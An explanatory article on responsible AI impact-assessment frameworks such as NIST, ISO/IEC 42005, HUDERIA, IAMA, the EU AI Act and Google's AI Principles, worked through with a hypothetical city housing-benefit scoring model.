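# Responsible AI assessment frameworks: how they judge whether an AI system is beneficial, and whether they change what organisations build

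## What an AI assessment framework is and how a review runs

A responsible AI framework is the set of rules, questions and procedures that an organisation or a government uses to decide whether an AI system may go ahead, and in what form. Companies apply them to new products, hospitals to software that flags sick patients, and public authorities to tools that help officials handle cases. The central part is usually an impact assessment, a structured document in which the people proposing a system describe its purpose, whom it affects, what good and harm they expect from it, and what they will do about the harm. Someone else then reads the document and approves, restricts or rejects the system.

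*AI Governance Behind the Scenes* (Berrick, 2024), written for the non-profit Future of Privacy Forum, drew on consultations with more than 60 companies and found no common definition of "AI impact assessment". People use the word "framework" even more loosely, for at least four things.

A list of principles, such as fairness or transparency, gives a direction, but *A Scoping Study of Evaluation Practices for Responsible AI Tools* (Berman, Goyal and Madaio, 2024) notes that principles are generally too abstract for practitioners to apply directly. A management standard is more concrete. It covers how an organisation runs its AI work as a whole, including who is responsible for what, which records staff keep and how managers check that the process works. The best-known example is ISO/IEC 42001, published by two international standards bodies. An impact assessment deals with a particular system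 and its uses. In May 2025 the same bodies published separate guidance on how to carry one out, ISO/IEC 42005, with chapters on timing, responsibilities, thresholds for sensitive uses, approval and monitoring (ISO/IEC, 2025). The review body is the person, team or committee that reads the assessment and decides whether to approve the system. A company can have principles and a certified management system without giving anyone the power to refuse approval.

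Microsoft has most of these layers in-house. Its *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026* (2026) describes a set of principles, an internal Standard that turns them into requirements for product teams, and an Office of Responsible AI that works with those teams on high-impact uses. The safety frameworks of frontier AI laboratories, the companies that train the most capable models, differ in that they set limits on dangerous capabilities, such as helping with weapons or escaping human control, and do not assess whether a product is worth building.

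*Co-designing an AI Impact Assessment Report Template* (Bogucka, Constantinides and colleagues, 2024) traces AI impact assessment to earlier practice in environmental protection, human rights and privacy, where somebody has to write down the likely effects of a project. Technology companies took it up around 2018. Microsoft commissioned a human rights impact assessment of AI that year and wrote the first version of its Responsible AI Standard in 2019. By 2021, according to Bogucka and colleagues, 38 distinct methods of AI impact assessment were in circulation. Governments and standards bodies followed. The US standards agency NIST published a voluntary risk framework in 2023, and ISO/IEC 42001 came out the same year. The EU's AI Act of 2024 requires an assessment of effects on fundamental rights for certain high-risk uses, many of them in public services.

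### One proposal from intake to monitoring

Imagine a city that receives 40,000 applications for housing benefit a year. Its caseworkers have time to give 2,000 of them an extra check, ringing the landlord and asking for payslips. They currently choose those 2,000 at random, and about 100 turn out to contain a serious error. The benefits department wants a model that scores every application for the likelihood of error, so that caseworkers can check the 2,000 with the highest scores. *Using AI responsibly*, by the advocacy group AlgorithmWatch, lists wrongful suspicion of social security fraud among the harms that careless use of such systems has already caused.

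A review of this proposal could follow the form that Microsoft published in 2022 for outsiders to learn from. (Microsoft has since rebuilt the Standard behind it, but the sequence is still a good guide to what reviewers want to know.)

The review begins with intake, when the department's project manager registers the idea, ideally before anyone starts building it. Microsoft's *Responsible AI Standard, v2* places the assessment at the stage when a team defines the product's vision and requirements, and makes approval a condition for starting development. Some of the companies that Berrick consulted run all their risk reviews through a single intake. This would suit the city, because the model uses personal data and the same team would otherwise have to answer the same questions again on a privacy form.

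The next step is triage, which decides how much review a proposal gets. At Microsoft, staff now answer a small set of factual questions, and a system automatically routes the proposal to the requirements that apply, with quality control to catch misrouted cases. Under the triggers in Microsoft's *Responsible AI Impact Assessment Template* (2022), the city's model would go straight to closer review because it could affect someone's access to social welfare benefits. A tool that summarises council minutes probably would not. The answers may understate the risk, because the project manager who gives them has every reason to want a light review and may sincerely believe that a model which "only" picks files for checking decides nothing about anyone.

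The department then describes the system's purpose and users. Microsoft's *Responsible AI Impact Assessment Guide* (2022) has teams state who will use the system, how they do the task today, what value the system should deliver and how that improves on the present situation. The city intends caseworkers in the benefits office to use the system to choose applications for an extra check before payment. The team also lists uses it is not designing for. In Microsoft's worked example, a model that predicts how long surgery patients will stay in hospital, the list includes insurers denying claims for stays longer than predicted. For the city, the obvious unintended use is a caseworker refusing an application because of its score.

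At this stage the city can also ask whether it needs a model at all. Microsoft's guide calls for evidence that the system is a better solution than other approaches. Its example of an unfit system is one whose makers promise efficiency without evidence that it solves the problem. Half the city's errors, for instance, might come from one confusing question about household income, and a better form would remove them for the cost of printing it. This section of the assessment will be hard to complete if the city is buying the model from a vendor. Many of the companies Berrick consulted have trouble getting information from outside developers, who may be unable or unwilling to explain how they trained their models.

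A group lists the people affected by the system, starting with caseworkers and applicants and then adding people who never use it, such as landlords waiting for rent and children in the household. Microsoft recommends a mixed team for this task. AlgorithmWatch has gone further and combined its checklists with a panel method that includes employees who use a system and people affected by it. A benefits applicant might well point out what analysts would miss, such as that a three-week delay in payment can lead to an eviction notice.

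For each group, the team then enters benefits and harms, including what happens when the model is wrong. Frameworks differ in which benefits and harms they count. In the first round these entries are guesses, because nobody has built anything yet. Suppose the committee allows a prototype, and the city's analysts test it on the files from past random checks. The result suggests that the 2,000 highest-scoring applications would contain about 300 errors, compared with 100 in a random draw, so the number of people checked unnecessarily would fall from 1,900 to 1,700. However, the model would concentrate these unnecessary checks on certain kinds of people, probably those with irregular wages or frequent moves, who may be checked every year, whereas the random draw spreads them evenly over all applicants.

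Mitigations are changes meant to reduce such harms. The department drafts them, and lawyers, privacy staff and data scientists comment. The department could keep paying the benefit during a check, set a ten-day limit, and drop postcode from the model's inputs. It could also continue to choose 400 of the 2,000 checks at random. It would then miss a few dozen more errors a year, but could see whether the model still finds errors at a higher rate than random selection. Deciding whether these measures are enough takes judgement. Berrick reports that companies often struggle to tell whether they have reduced a risk to an acceptable level, partly because many of the risks have no standard measures.

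At several of Berrick's companies, the decision then goes to a committee with members from legal, security, privacy and data ethics teams, and a high-risk case can go as far up as the chief executive. Elsewhere, fewer people are involved. In New Zealand, Whitman, Atkinson and Garland (a chief information security officer, a solutions lead and a business analyst) used Microsoft's template to assess GovGPT, a pilot chatbot for government information. Their *Responsible AI Impact Assessment for Project GovGPT* names two reviewers, the head of AI and a senior lawyer who was also the privacy officer. Decision rules also vary between frameworks. The city's committee reviews the proposal twice, before development and again before launch, and the second time it approves a one-year trial on condition that payments continue during checks.

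Monitoring starts at launch. Caseworkers report how many checks find errors, and for which groups of applicants, since a change in the rent rules could make last year's patterns useless. Microsoft's template also calls for the assessment to be updated at least once a year, before each new release stage and whenever the team adds an intended use. So if the tax office asks for the scores for a new use, the department has to go back to the committee.

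### What the assessment might have changed

If the trial goes ahead, the assessment might have changed whether a form got completed, whether the department revised the system, whether the system went ahead, and whether people in the city are better off. Judging whether the assessment did any good requires separate evidence for each of these effects.

Completed forms are the easiest evidence to count, but also the weakest. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026) scores process and outcome separately, so a team can earn the top mark for process by evaluating all the potential impacts of its system and still get the bottom mark for outcome because the benefits do not outweigh the harms. People may also resist engaging with the forms. *I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model* (2025) began as an effort to introduce better templates and checklists at a technology organisation, but concluded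 that practitioners' resistance to engaging with them was the more pressing problem. That study drew on a handful of interviews at one organisation, but the worry is common. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026), a review of 161 studies, reports practitioners' concern that documentation may turn into a compliance exercise.

A design change is better evidence that somebody read the assessment. To find one, a researcher has to compare the design before and after the review, which few organisations make possible. Even a revised system may be one that the organisation should have dropped. Berrick describes risk managers who warn that a use is very risky, and whose leadership, under market pressure, asks them to focus on managing the risk instead. In such cases the list of mitigations grows because refusing the use was never an option.

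Whether a system goes ahead matters more, but neither approval nor rejection is good in itself. If the city's committee had turned the model down, caseworkers would have gone on checking 1,900 correct applications a year and missing errors they could have found. But approval doesn't guarantee good results either. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026) describes examples from US courts. When Virginia introduced risk scores for sentencing in felony cases, judges responded to the scores, but the expected gains in public safety did not follow. In a randomised trial of another tool, which scores people awaiting trial, giving judges the score made little overall difference to their decisions or to what the arrested people did afterwards. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) notes that a tool could predict perfectly and still change no outcomes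 if the people who make the decisions ignore it. The city's caseworkers might ignore the score, or they might rely on it so heavily that an "extra check" becomes a search for reasons to refuse.

To learn whether applicants are better off, the city has to measure outcomes such as late payments, wrongful refusals, money recovered and rent arrears. It also has to compare decisions made with the system to decisions made without it, which *Bridging Predictions and Interventions* (2026) describes as the usual approach. The 400 random checks already give the city a rough picture of how much the model helps find errors.

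The committee's files don't show what the assessment added. Measuring that would require the same city with the same proposal and no review, which doesn't exist. The department's lawyer might have insisted on continued payments anyway, in which case the committee's condition changed nothing. Or the larger effect may lie outside the files, if another department had a worse idea and, with the committee in mind, never submitted it, since nobody records such decisions. A high approval rate is therefore close to uninformative on its own, because a lax committee and one so feared that only sound proposals reach it could both approve 95 per cent.

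The obvious substitutes also have problems. Comparing the years before and after a framework is introduced doesn't separate its effect from the effect of whatever prompted it, often a scandal or a new law. Comparing organisations that have a framework with those that don't has a similar problem, because careful organisations are more likely to adopt one. Randomly exempting some proposals from review would answer much of the question, but a city council would probably not vote for it when the proposals affect people's rent.

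Researchers have mostly tested whether responsible AI tools are usable, which is easier than testing whether they are effective. Berman and colleagues reviewed 37 publications that evaluate 27 such tools, including checklists, documentation templates and software as well as assessments. Most of the evaluations tested whether people could work with the tool, typically with a few participants in a lab. They largely did not examine effectiveness, which Berman and colleagues define as a causal link between using the tool and a desired outcome in a given setting. Controlled experiments are also rare in the wider literature. Of the 161 studies that Deng and colleagues reviewed, 106 used interviews and two ran controlled experiments. Interviews are a good way to learn what practitioners believe a review changed, but they are much weaker evidence of what would have happened without it, because the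 practitioners did not see that either.

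## How the frameworks define benefit and harm

The city's committee can't tell whether the housing benefit model does more good than harm until somebody decides what to count. The benefit could be the 200 extra errors that caseworkers would find each year, the money the city would recover, or the drop in unnecessary checks. These goals can conflict. A city that cares only about money would go after the largest payments and ignore how many families it bothers. Public frameworks specify some of what to count and leave the rest to the people who fill in the form.

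The AI Risk Management Framework, which NIST is now revising, lists things an organisation should know or have in place under the headings govern, map, measure and manage. The final draft of ISO/IEC 42005, *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — AI system impact assessment* (2025), defines the subject of an impact assessment as effects on individuals, groups and societies.

The other two start from human rights. HUDERIA is a non-binding method from the Council of Europe, the intergovernmental body behind the European Convention on Human Rights. The Council of Europe's *HUDERIA Methodology and Model* (2026) combines the method with lists of risk factors for assessors to work through. Dutch public bodies can use the Government of the Netherlands' *Impact Assessment Fundamental rights and algorithms* (2022), known by its Dutch initials, IAMA. Teams using IAMA work through why they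 want an algorithm, what data and method it will use, how staff will use the output, and which fundamental rights are at stake.

| Framework | What counts as a benefit | How assessors grade harm | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIST | Good effects on individuals, communities, organisations, society and the planet, with business value as a separate item | Likelihood and magnitude, set against the organisation's own tolerance for risk | The organisation's leadership |
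| ISO/IEC 42005 | Good effects on individuals, groups and societies | Magnitude and likelihood, under the same headings as benefits | Whoever the organisation's approval procedure names |
| Council of Europe, HUDERIA | Meeting the deployer's needs, plus wider social benefits | Seriousness, reach, reversibility and probability | The public authority or the project team |
| Government of the Netherlands, IAMA | The intended effects of the algorithm and the values behind it | Seriousness of the interference with each right | The organisation that wants the algorithm |

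### Whose benefit, and compared with what

The definition in ISO/IEC 42005 leaves out the organisation's own gain. A company that replaces its call centre with a chatbot would record the effects on callers and staff, but the saving would go in a financial assessment, which ISO/IEC treats as a separate exercise to be coordinated with the impact assessment. NIST covers both kinds of effect in the same framework. The Council of Europe counts the deployer's needs and also "additional social benefits" beyond the system's main purpose, which favours the proposer. The city could claim, for example, that its model will restore public confidence in the welfare system, which would be hard to disprove.

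Headings also affect what people write down. The part of ISO/IEC 42005 on benefits and harms covers accountability, transparency, fairness, privacy, reliability, safety, explainability and environmental impact, according to the contents list of the identical Australian edition, Standards Australia's *Information technology* (2025). These headings suit harms better than benefits. A scoring model can easily damage an applicant's privacy, but few cities would build one to improve privacy. They would build it to find more errors, and that reason goes under a separate heading for the system's purpose, well away from the harms it is supposed to justify.

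The guidance for Dutch public bodies has them discuss their reasons for wanting a system, its intended effects and the underlying values before they discuss data or methods. This is probably the right order, because a team that has already seen an impressive demonstration will find it hard to go back and ask why it wanted the system.

The choice of baseline, meaning what would happen without the system, can matter more than anything else on the assessment form. Judging by the random checks, the city's 40,000 applications should contain about 2,000 errors, and the model would catch 200 more of them than random checks would. But if the confusing question about household income causes half the errors, a better application form would prevent about 1,000, and random checks would still catch about 50 of the rest. Against that baseline of about 1,050 errors prevented or caught, the model looks like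 a poor idea.

NIST and the Council of Europe both recommend comparing an AI system with the alternatives. NIST wants expected benefits and costs "compared with appropriate benchmarks" and asks organisations to consider workable non-AI alternatives. *Map*, a chapter of the online playbook that accompanies NIST's framework, suggests comparing the system's performance with that of humans. The Council of Europe asks teams to consider whether existing technologies and processes would solve the problem better, and to pay particular attention to any risk that AI adds to the present situation. This advice is sound, but the proposer still chooses the alternatives. For example, a benefits department with a budget for a model but no authority over the application form will tend to compare the model with random checks rather than with changes to the form.

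Assessors who look only at total benefit can also miss who is harmed. The Council of Europe asks how equitable the system's effects will be across groups, and has assessors look at each group's exposure, meaning the proportion of its members whom the system harms. Suppose that 4,000 of the city's applicants have irregular wages and receive 900 of the 1,700 unnecessary checks the model would cause. Their exposure would be 22.5 per cent, compared with 4.75 per cent for everyone under random selection. The average across all applicants would fall slightly, to 4.25 per cent. A committee that saw only the average would approve a system that makes these 4,000 people nearly five times as likely to face an unnecessary check as they would be under random selection.

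HUDERIA also has assessors record benefits because a system that helps people can discriminate in whom it helps. NIST warns that a system whose predictions are roughly balanced across demographic groups may still be useless to people who have disabilities or lack a decent internet connection.

None of the four frameworks prescribes a unit for measuring benefit and harm, which is understandable in guidance meant for everything from chatbots to border control. NIST includes non-monetary costs, and the Council of Europe lets teams use numbers, a risk matrix or plain judgement. Without a common unit, two committees could read the same form and reach opposite decisions without either breaking a rule. Some hospitals do calculate a single score, called net benefit, for models that predict illness.

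Uncertainty about harms gets more attention than uncertainty about benefits. Organisations using NIST's framework estimate how likely each effect is, using evidence such as past uses in similar settings and public reports of incidents, and they document the risks they cannot measure. The playbook also suggests that an organisation consider rejecting a system whose risks are too difficult to map. It makes no similar suggestion for systems whose benefits are hard to establish, though these are surely more common.

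The organisation that wants the system usually makes these judgements itself. ISO/IEC's draft lets the assessment process vary with the organisation's appetite for risk and with the competitive landscape, so a company could adopt a lighter process because its rivals have one. NIST makes executives responsible for decisions about risk, but it calls for people from outside the development team to take part in regular assessments and states in its playbook that decisions to proceed should be independent of anyone's financial or reputational interest. HUDERIA lets teams skip consulting affected people. The Government of the Netherlands (2024), drawing on trials of its assessment, advises that an objective person other than the project's manager should lead the discussion.

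NIST says users of its framework can expect benefits that include explicit decisions on whether to go ahead with an AI system. It left to future work the task of evaluating whether users get these benefits.

### Do proposers have to show that the benefit is real?

All four frameworks deal with benefits as well as harms, and NIST recommends basing the decision to deploy on relative risks, impacts, costs and benefits. A common complaint is that the frameworks make proposers itemise the harms but let them simply assert the benefits. This is unfair as a description of what the texts cover, but the complaint is stronger about how much evidence they require for harms and for benefits.

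Under NIST's framework, an organisation examines and documents a system's potential benefits, and estimates the likelihood and magnitude of both good and bad effects. Benefits and harms get roughly equal treatment at this stage. But the next stage, measurement, begins with selecting metrics for the risks, starting with the most significant, and then covers safety, security, privacy, fairness, environmental impact and more. The requirement closest to a test of benefit is to demonstrate that the system is valid and reliable, but a valid and reliable system may still not be worth having. The organisation determines whether the system achieves its stated objectives only later, when deciding whether to proceed.

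The playbook lists questions that an organisation can answer in writing. The three under potential benefits are whether the organisation has told end users about the benefits, whether it has given them training material and disclaimers, and whether it has a risk management system. An organisation could answer yes to all three even if its product were useless. The list for costs includes a more searching question, about how consistently the organisation measures progress towards its goals. The playbook's suggested actions on benefits are better than its questions. They include documenting how well the system works and collecting feedback from the people it might affect.

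HUDERIA comes closer to a real test of benefit, because a proposer who took its questions seriously would have trouble answering them with a vague claim. Early on, a team considers what the Council of Europe calls "zero questions" to help determine whether the benefits outweigh the risks. Along with the comparison with existing processes, these cover whether the system will meet the deployer's needs, whether the data are good enough for it to be effective and safe, whether the organisation has the staff and money to manage the risks, and how people might misuse it.

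The team then examines the harms a second time, in much more detail, but not the benefits. For each possible harm, it rates how serious the harm would be, how many people it would affect and for how long, how far the victims could return to their earlier situation, and how likely the harm is. The Council of Europe also suggests ways of combining these ratings into a level of risk. There is no equivalent scale for benefits, so the team has to compare detailed ratings of harms with a paragraph describing benefits. Microsoft's guide is more demanding about benefits than most of the public texts, because it calls for evidence that a system is a better solution than the alternatives.

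There is a decent argument for giving harm more space than benefit. Proposers will argue for the benefits unprompted, because that is how they get their budgets, whereas the people who may be harmed rarely take part in the discussion. A form that spends most of its pages on harm corrects for this. But a proposer's enthusiasm doesn't show that the benefit is real, and if there is no benefit, even a small harm is unjustified.

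This matters most when the system doesn't work. A team that assumes the vendor's claims are true will list the dangers of an accurate model, such as a caseworker misusing a correct score, but overlook those of an inaccurate one. In the city's case, a worthless model would send caseworkers to 2,000 applications no more likely to contain errors than any others. It would also give them a false reason to suspect the applicants, and privacy safeguards and appeal procedures would fix neither problem.

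The newer texts partly address this objection. NIST's playbook lists failure to function as a cause of harm, and advises organisations to evaluate scientific claims about a system's performance and benefits before designing it. HUDERIA's question about data quality is also useful, because a model trained on unsuitable records may never work. Neither text specifies how much evidence is enough.

A good test result may be weak evidence that an AI system will be valuable where it is used. In *Making AI Evaluation Deployment-Relevant Through Context Specification*, Holmes, Lacerda and Schwartz (2026) argue that most evaluations measure what a model can do, while an organisation needs to know what will happen once its own staff use it. Their example is a publicly owned rail operator with 1,000 employees that wants to hire operations controllers in 20 regions. A vendor sells it software that ranks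 applicants and a chatbot that answers recruiters' questions about them, promising speed and consistency.

The operator's staff have other concerns, including whether the tool saves time or creates rework, whether recruiters will lose skills by relying on it, and whether blame for a bad hire will shift to front-line workers. An accuracy score measures none of these. Busy recruiters might also call whoever is at the top of the list, in which case a small ranking error could have a large effect on who gets an interview.

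Holmes and colleagues propose that evaluators define what matters in a particular workplace before choosing metrics. Evaluators would first collect concerns from the people involved, turn each into something observable, and describe how the tool could plausibly cause it. They would then decide what they can learn from the model's outputs and what they can learn only by watching people work with it. Holmes and colleagues warn that without this preparation, evaluators may credit or blame the model for effects of workload or incentives.

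The diagnosis is convincing, but the remedy is untested, because the rail operator is an illustration and nobody measured whether the procedure led to a better decision. The remedy also creates a problem for review committees, because the best evidence of benefit comes from watching the system in use, which they can do only after approving that use. The obvious solution, provided that someone is willing to end it, is a limited trial like the one the city's committee approved.

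### When rights limit the weighing

Some critics object to weighing benefits against harms at all, so better evidence of benefit would not satisfy them. Suppose the model finds 200 more errors a year, each of which would have cost the city €1,000. That saves €200,000 a year, or 50 cents for each of the city's 400,000 residents. Suppose delays from the checks also cause four families to be evicted. If the committee assigns a low enough monetary value to each eviction, the model passes. These critics argue that no number of 50-cent gains should count as a reason to put a family out of its home, and that a committee that adds up gains and losses will eventually approve something like this.

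HUDERIA separates the question of whether the benefits outweigh the risks from the question of whether the use is incompatible with respect for human rights, democracy and the rule of law. If the team decides that the use is incompatible, the later steps are unnecessary. *Towards a meaningful implementation of Article 27 under the IAACT* (2025), a paper by the Spanish consumer federation CECU on the rights assessment in the EU's AI Act, similarly calls for refusal to be possible at any time, either because a system crosses a red line or because its proposer can't justify the interference with rights as proportionate.

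Judging whether an interference is "proportionate" means weighing it against the benefits. European human rights law allows no exceptions to a few rights, such as freedom from torture. A public authority may interfere with most others, including privacy, if it has a legitimate aim, the measure serves that aim, no milder measure would do, and the interference isn't excessive for what it achieves. The Dutch assessment follows the same general logic. Officials identify the right and any specific legislation, rate the seriousness of the interference, and then look for a justification. *Fundamental Rights and Algorithms Impact Assessment (FRAIA)*, a page by Data School, which developed the assessment, sums up the central test as whether the effect on an individual is proportionate to the algorithm's purpose.

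So rights-based assessors also weigh benefits against harms, but only at the end and under stricter conditions. In one respect they should be harder on weak benefits than a committee that only compares benefits and harms. A model that doesn't find errors can't serve its aim, so it fails before any weighing. It also fails if a better form would achieve the same with less intrusion. To apply this test properly, officials would need evidence of benefit that proposers often don't have to supply.

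The rights-based approach has its own weaknesses. Rights can be at stake on both sides, because the model could also find errors that leave a family receiving less than it is owed. Any list of rights is also open to dispute. *Delivering on the Promise of the Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments* (Lasek-Markey and Hogan, 2025) argues that AI can affect rights beyond the 23 that the AI Act identifies. Proportionality has no unit of measurement, so two conscientious officials could disagree about whether a three-week delay is excessive, much as two committees could disagree about its cost.

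When a system could cause severe and irreversible harm to a few people, such as eviction, it seems right to set a limit that its benefits cannot override. Most proposals carry less serious risks. If the city continues benefit payments during checks, the remaining harm is extra paperwork for people with irregular wages, which hardly any court would forbid outright. The decision then depends on how much good the model does, and the rights-based frameworks have no better way of measuring that than the others.

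### How members of the public reason about it

People outside the review process use both kinds of argument. In *Diverse Perspectives on AI*, Mun, Au Yeong and colleagues (2025) surveyed 197 people recruited online, aiming for a mix of ages and ethnic groups. About half judged five systems that would do a professional's job, such as a lawyer's or a telemarketer's. The others judged five personal health tools, ranging from one that gives medical advice to one that suggests tastier food. For each system, participants said whether it should be developed, how confident they were, why they thought so and what would change their minds.

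The personal tools were much more popular, with an average of 84 per cent in favour, compared with 59 per cent for the professional systems. Support differed even more between particular uses. About 83 per cent favoured an AI for IT support, but only about 38 per cent favoured one that would teach in an elementary school, and opinion on an AI lawyer was almost evenly divided.

Mun and colleagues then sorted the written answers by type of reasoning. Some used cost-benefit reasoning, for example that a system would give more people access to medical advice. Others appealed to a rule, for example that human interaction is better, whatever the results. Cost-benefit reasoning was more common overall and appeared in 91 per cent of the answers about IT support. Appeals to a rule were most frequent for the teacher (30 per cent) and the lawyer (22 per cent), the two systems with the least support.

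This pattern is tentative because it rests on ten short descriptions, and people may well dislike a system first and find a principle to justify it afterwards. A language model classified the answers, although its labels for these two kinds of reasoning agreed almost perfectly with those of human annotators on a sample of 100 answers. The result still fits the dispute over rights fairly well, since people are willing to weigh benefits against harms when the stakes seem ordinary, but some stop doing so when a machine would take over something they think a person should do.

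What would change people's minds is more directly useful to a review committee. How well the system works came up most often, in 53 per cent of the answers, for instance if a medical tool often missed the right diagnosis. Effects on society, such as lost jobs, came up in 42 per cent, and the way people would use the system in 32 per cent. How well the system works is therefore the question most likely to change the public's mind, yet it is the one many assessments handle least thoroughly. However, people who opposed a system most often mentioned effects on society, and better accuracy would do little to win them over.

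One of the ten systems, which would interview people to determine whether they are eligible for government support, resembles the city's model. Fairness came up in about three quarters of the answers about this system. One participant favoured it because it might be less biased than a human. Another would accept it only if it screened applications and left the decisions to people, which is roughly what the city intends.

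The answers also depended on who gave them. With other characteristics held constant, participants who were not men were about 15 percentage points less likely to be in favour than men. People who often used generative AI were more favourable than those who rarely did, while people who knew more about AI ethics were less favourable than those who knew less. A committee of enthusiastic users is therefore likely to find more systems acceptable than the applicants would.

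## What gets a system approved, restricted or rejected

Once a committee has listed a system's benefits and harms, it can reach a decision in several ways. It can refuse certain uses whatever their benefits, as in the EU's AI Act; weigh the benefits against the harms, as in Google's AI Principles; or award points for risk and attach conditions to a high total, as in the Canadian government's questionnaire. Many organisations mix these methods. The city's housing benefit model would fare differently under each one.

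### Banned and high-risk uses in the EU

Article 5 of the EU's AI Act lists prohibited uses of AI. *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the Act from the law firm Osborne Clarke, gives the current wording. Nobody may sell or use AI that manipulates people into harmful decisions, exploits their age, disability or poverty, or builds facial recognition databases by scraping photographs indiscriminately. Employers and schools may not use AI to infer people's emotions, except for medical or safety reasons. Article 5 also prohibits some kinds of social scoring, and predicting from a profile alone that someone will commit a crime.

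In July 2026 the EU amended the Act through the Digital Omnibus, a law that added bans on AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material or realistic sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. According to Abreu Advogados' *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI* (2026), these bans apply from 2 December 2026, later than the rest of Article 5.

Most of the bans on the list of prohibited uses come with conditions, so applying them takes judgement. Manipulation is illegal only if it causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to. The ban on non-consensual sexual images extends to general image generators that could foreseeably produce them, but only if the provider lacks reasonable safeguards, such as good filters.

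The Act's rules on live facial recognition by police come close to a balancing test. Police may use it in public places only for a few purposes, such as finding abducted people or preventing a terrorist attack, and normally only after a court or an independent authority has authorised it. The court or authority has to consider how serious, probable and widespread the harm would be if the police did not use the system, and the consequences for everyone's rights if they did. The Act does not require this kind of comparison with a baseline for ordinary high-risk systems.

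Article 5 probably wouldn't stop the city, because its model scores people using information from their benefit applications to choose which of those applications to check. The model would be legally riskier if the analysts added records of parking fines or school absences. Applicants could then face delays because of behaviour that has nothing to do with housing, which starts to look like social scoring. It would also be riskier if the department set out to predict fraud, which is a crime, rather than error, because the ban on profiling people as likely offenders might apply. The scores could be much the same whether the model predicts fraud or error, so the legal risk depends a good deal on how the department defines the model's purpose.

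The EU puts uses it considers risky but acceptable in a high-risk class. This class covers AI built into products that already need safety approval, and stand-alone uses listed in an annex to the Act. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* lists employment, education, migration and access to essential services among the fields the annex covers. The city's model very likely falls under one of the listed uses.

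A listed system is not classed as high-risk if it poses no significant risk, for instance because it only does preparatory work for a human assessment. The city's project manager, who thinks the model "only" picks files for checking, would probably claim this exemption. The claim would fail because the model profiles people, and a listed system that does so is always high-risk. In EU law, profiling means using personal data automatically to evaluate things such as a person's finances, reliability or behaviour.

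A high-risk system is still allowed, but it brings duties. The provider (the vendor, or the city if it builds the model itself) has to test the system and reduce its risks until those that remain are "judged to be acceptable". The Act doesn't specify who judges this. The city has to assign trained staff to oversee the model, tell applicants about it, and suspend it if there is reason to think the model endangers their health, safety or rights.

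As a public body, the city also has to assess the model's effect on fundamental rights before first using it. Article 27 sets out what this assessment contains:

- how the city will use the system in its own procedures
- how long and how often it will use the system
- which groups of people the system is likely to affect
- the specific risks of harm to those groups
- how staff will oversee the system
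- what the city will do if the harm occurs, including how people can complain

Article 27's list includes neither benefits nor a threshold for refusal. The city sends the results to a national regulator, but the article does not require the regulator's consent to go ahead. A department could therefore describe a serious risk of wrongful suspicion, add a complaints procedure, submit the form and launch the system, although data protection or discrimination law might still stop it. The Spanish consumer federation CECU wants refusal to be possible at any point in this assessment, which is more than the article provides.

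Elsewhere, the Act requires the European Commission to consider the size and likelihood of benefits to individuals and society when it decides whether to add a use to the high-risk list. In the EU, then, the weighing happens mostly when legislators and officials classify a type of use. This prevents the benefits department from getting its system into a lighter category with an optimistic forecast. But it also means the rights assessment is the same whether a model finds 300 errors or no more than random checks do.

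Most of these duties do not apply yet. The Digital Omnibus moved the start date for stand-alone high-risk systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and the date for AI built into regulated products to 2 August 2028. According to the recitals of *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), late technical standards and delays in setting up national authorities made compliance more burdensome than expected. The Commission's guidelines on which systems count as high-risk were also due in February 2026, but Paul, Weiss' *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus* describes them as new drafts at the time of the July amendment. If the city had started its one-year trial in November 2026, the trial could have finished before the rights assessment became compulsory.

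### Google's balancing test

Google's *Responsible AI Progress Report* (2025) describes a balancing test at the core of the company's AI Principles. Google aims to pursue projects where "the likely overall benefits substantially outweigh the foreseeable risks". Unlike Article 27, this test could stop a harmless system because it is useless. The test is very short, and reviewers have to decide how to interpret nearly every word.

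The test requires a benefit to be "likely" rather than just hoped for, but doesn't specify how much evidence is enough. The city has evidence from a trial on old files, which is stronger than a vendor's marketing material but doesn't show what caseworkers will do with the scores.

"Overall" refers to the total effect, so the housing benefit model would do well despite the extra checks on people with irregular wages. The wording doesn't require the people who bear the risk to share in the benefit, and it doesn't specify whether the company's own revenue counts as a benefit.

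Requiring benefits to "substantially" outweigh risks sets a margin of safety. This is sensible because proposers usually overestimate what a system will achieve, so one whose estimated benefits barely exceed its risks would probably do worse in practice. But Google gives no ratio, and by using "outweigh" it assumes that reviewers can measure benefits and risks on a common scale.

"Foreseeable" covers more harms than "likely", because an improbable harm still counts if the reviewers could have seen it coming. The wording therefore somewhat favours caution. Its weakness is that what people foresee depends on how hard they look. A team that never speaks to a benefits applicant will foresee few risks and find the test easy to pass. Google tries to limit this problem with a standard catalogue of AI risks and testers from outside the company.

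The committee still has considerable discretion, because the result can depend on the value it gives each harm. As a rough illustration, suppose as before that the model saves the city €200,000 a year and the delays it causes lead to four evictions. If the committee values the harm of each eviction at €20,000, the benefits are two and a half times the harms, which most people would call substantial. If it chooses €45,000, the benefits exceed the harms by only about 11 per cent, and the model should fail. If the city keeps paying the benefit during checks, nearly all the evictions disappear and the model passes comfortably at either value. A balancing test therefore gives proposers a strong reason to look for mitigations like this, which can turn a refusal into an approval.

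The test predates the 2025 report. Google's original AI Principles, published in June 2018, contained almost the same formula in one of their seven objectives, which was to be socially beneficial. The main difference was that benefits had to exceed the foreseeable "risks and downsides", which more clearly included drawbacks that were certain to arise.

Under the 2018 principles, Google weighed most proposals, but it also had a list of applications it would not pursue. The list ruled out weapons and other technologies whose main purpose is to injure people, surveillance that violates internationally accepted norms, and technologies whose purpose contravenes international law and human rights. Google refused these outright. A further item, on technologies likely to cause overall harm, was another balancing test, because it allowed Google to proceed where the benefits substantially outweighed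 the risks.

On 4 February 2025, Google removed the list, including its specific commitments on weapons and surveillance. It also replaced the seven objectives with three headings: bold innovation, responsible development, and collaboration. The balancing test moved to bold innovation. Google kept the references to international law and human rights, but now says that oversight and due diligence should align with them.

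In its progress report, the company explains the new principles by noting that AI has become a general-purpose technology that billions of people use daily. In a blog post announcing the change, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and James Manyika, a senior vice-president, added a geopolitical reason. They described a global competition for AI leadership and argued that democracies should lead, with companies and governments working together on AI that, among other things, supports national security.

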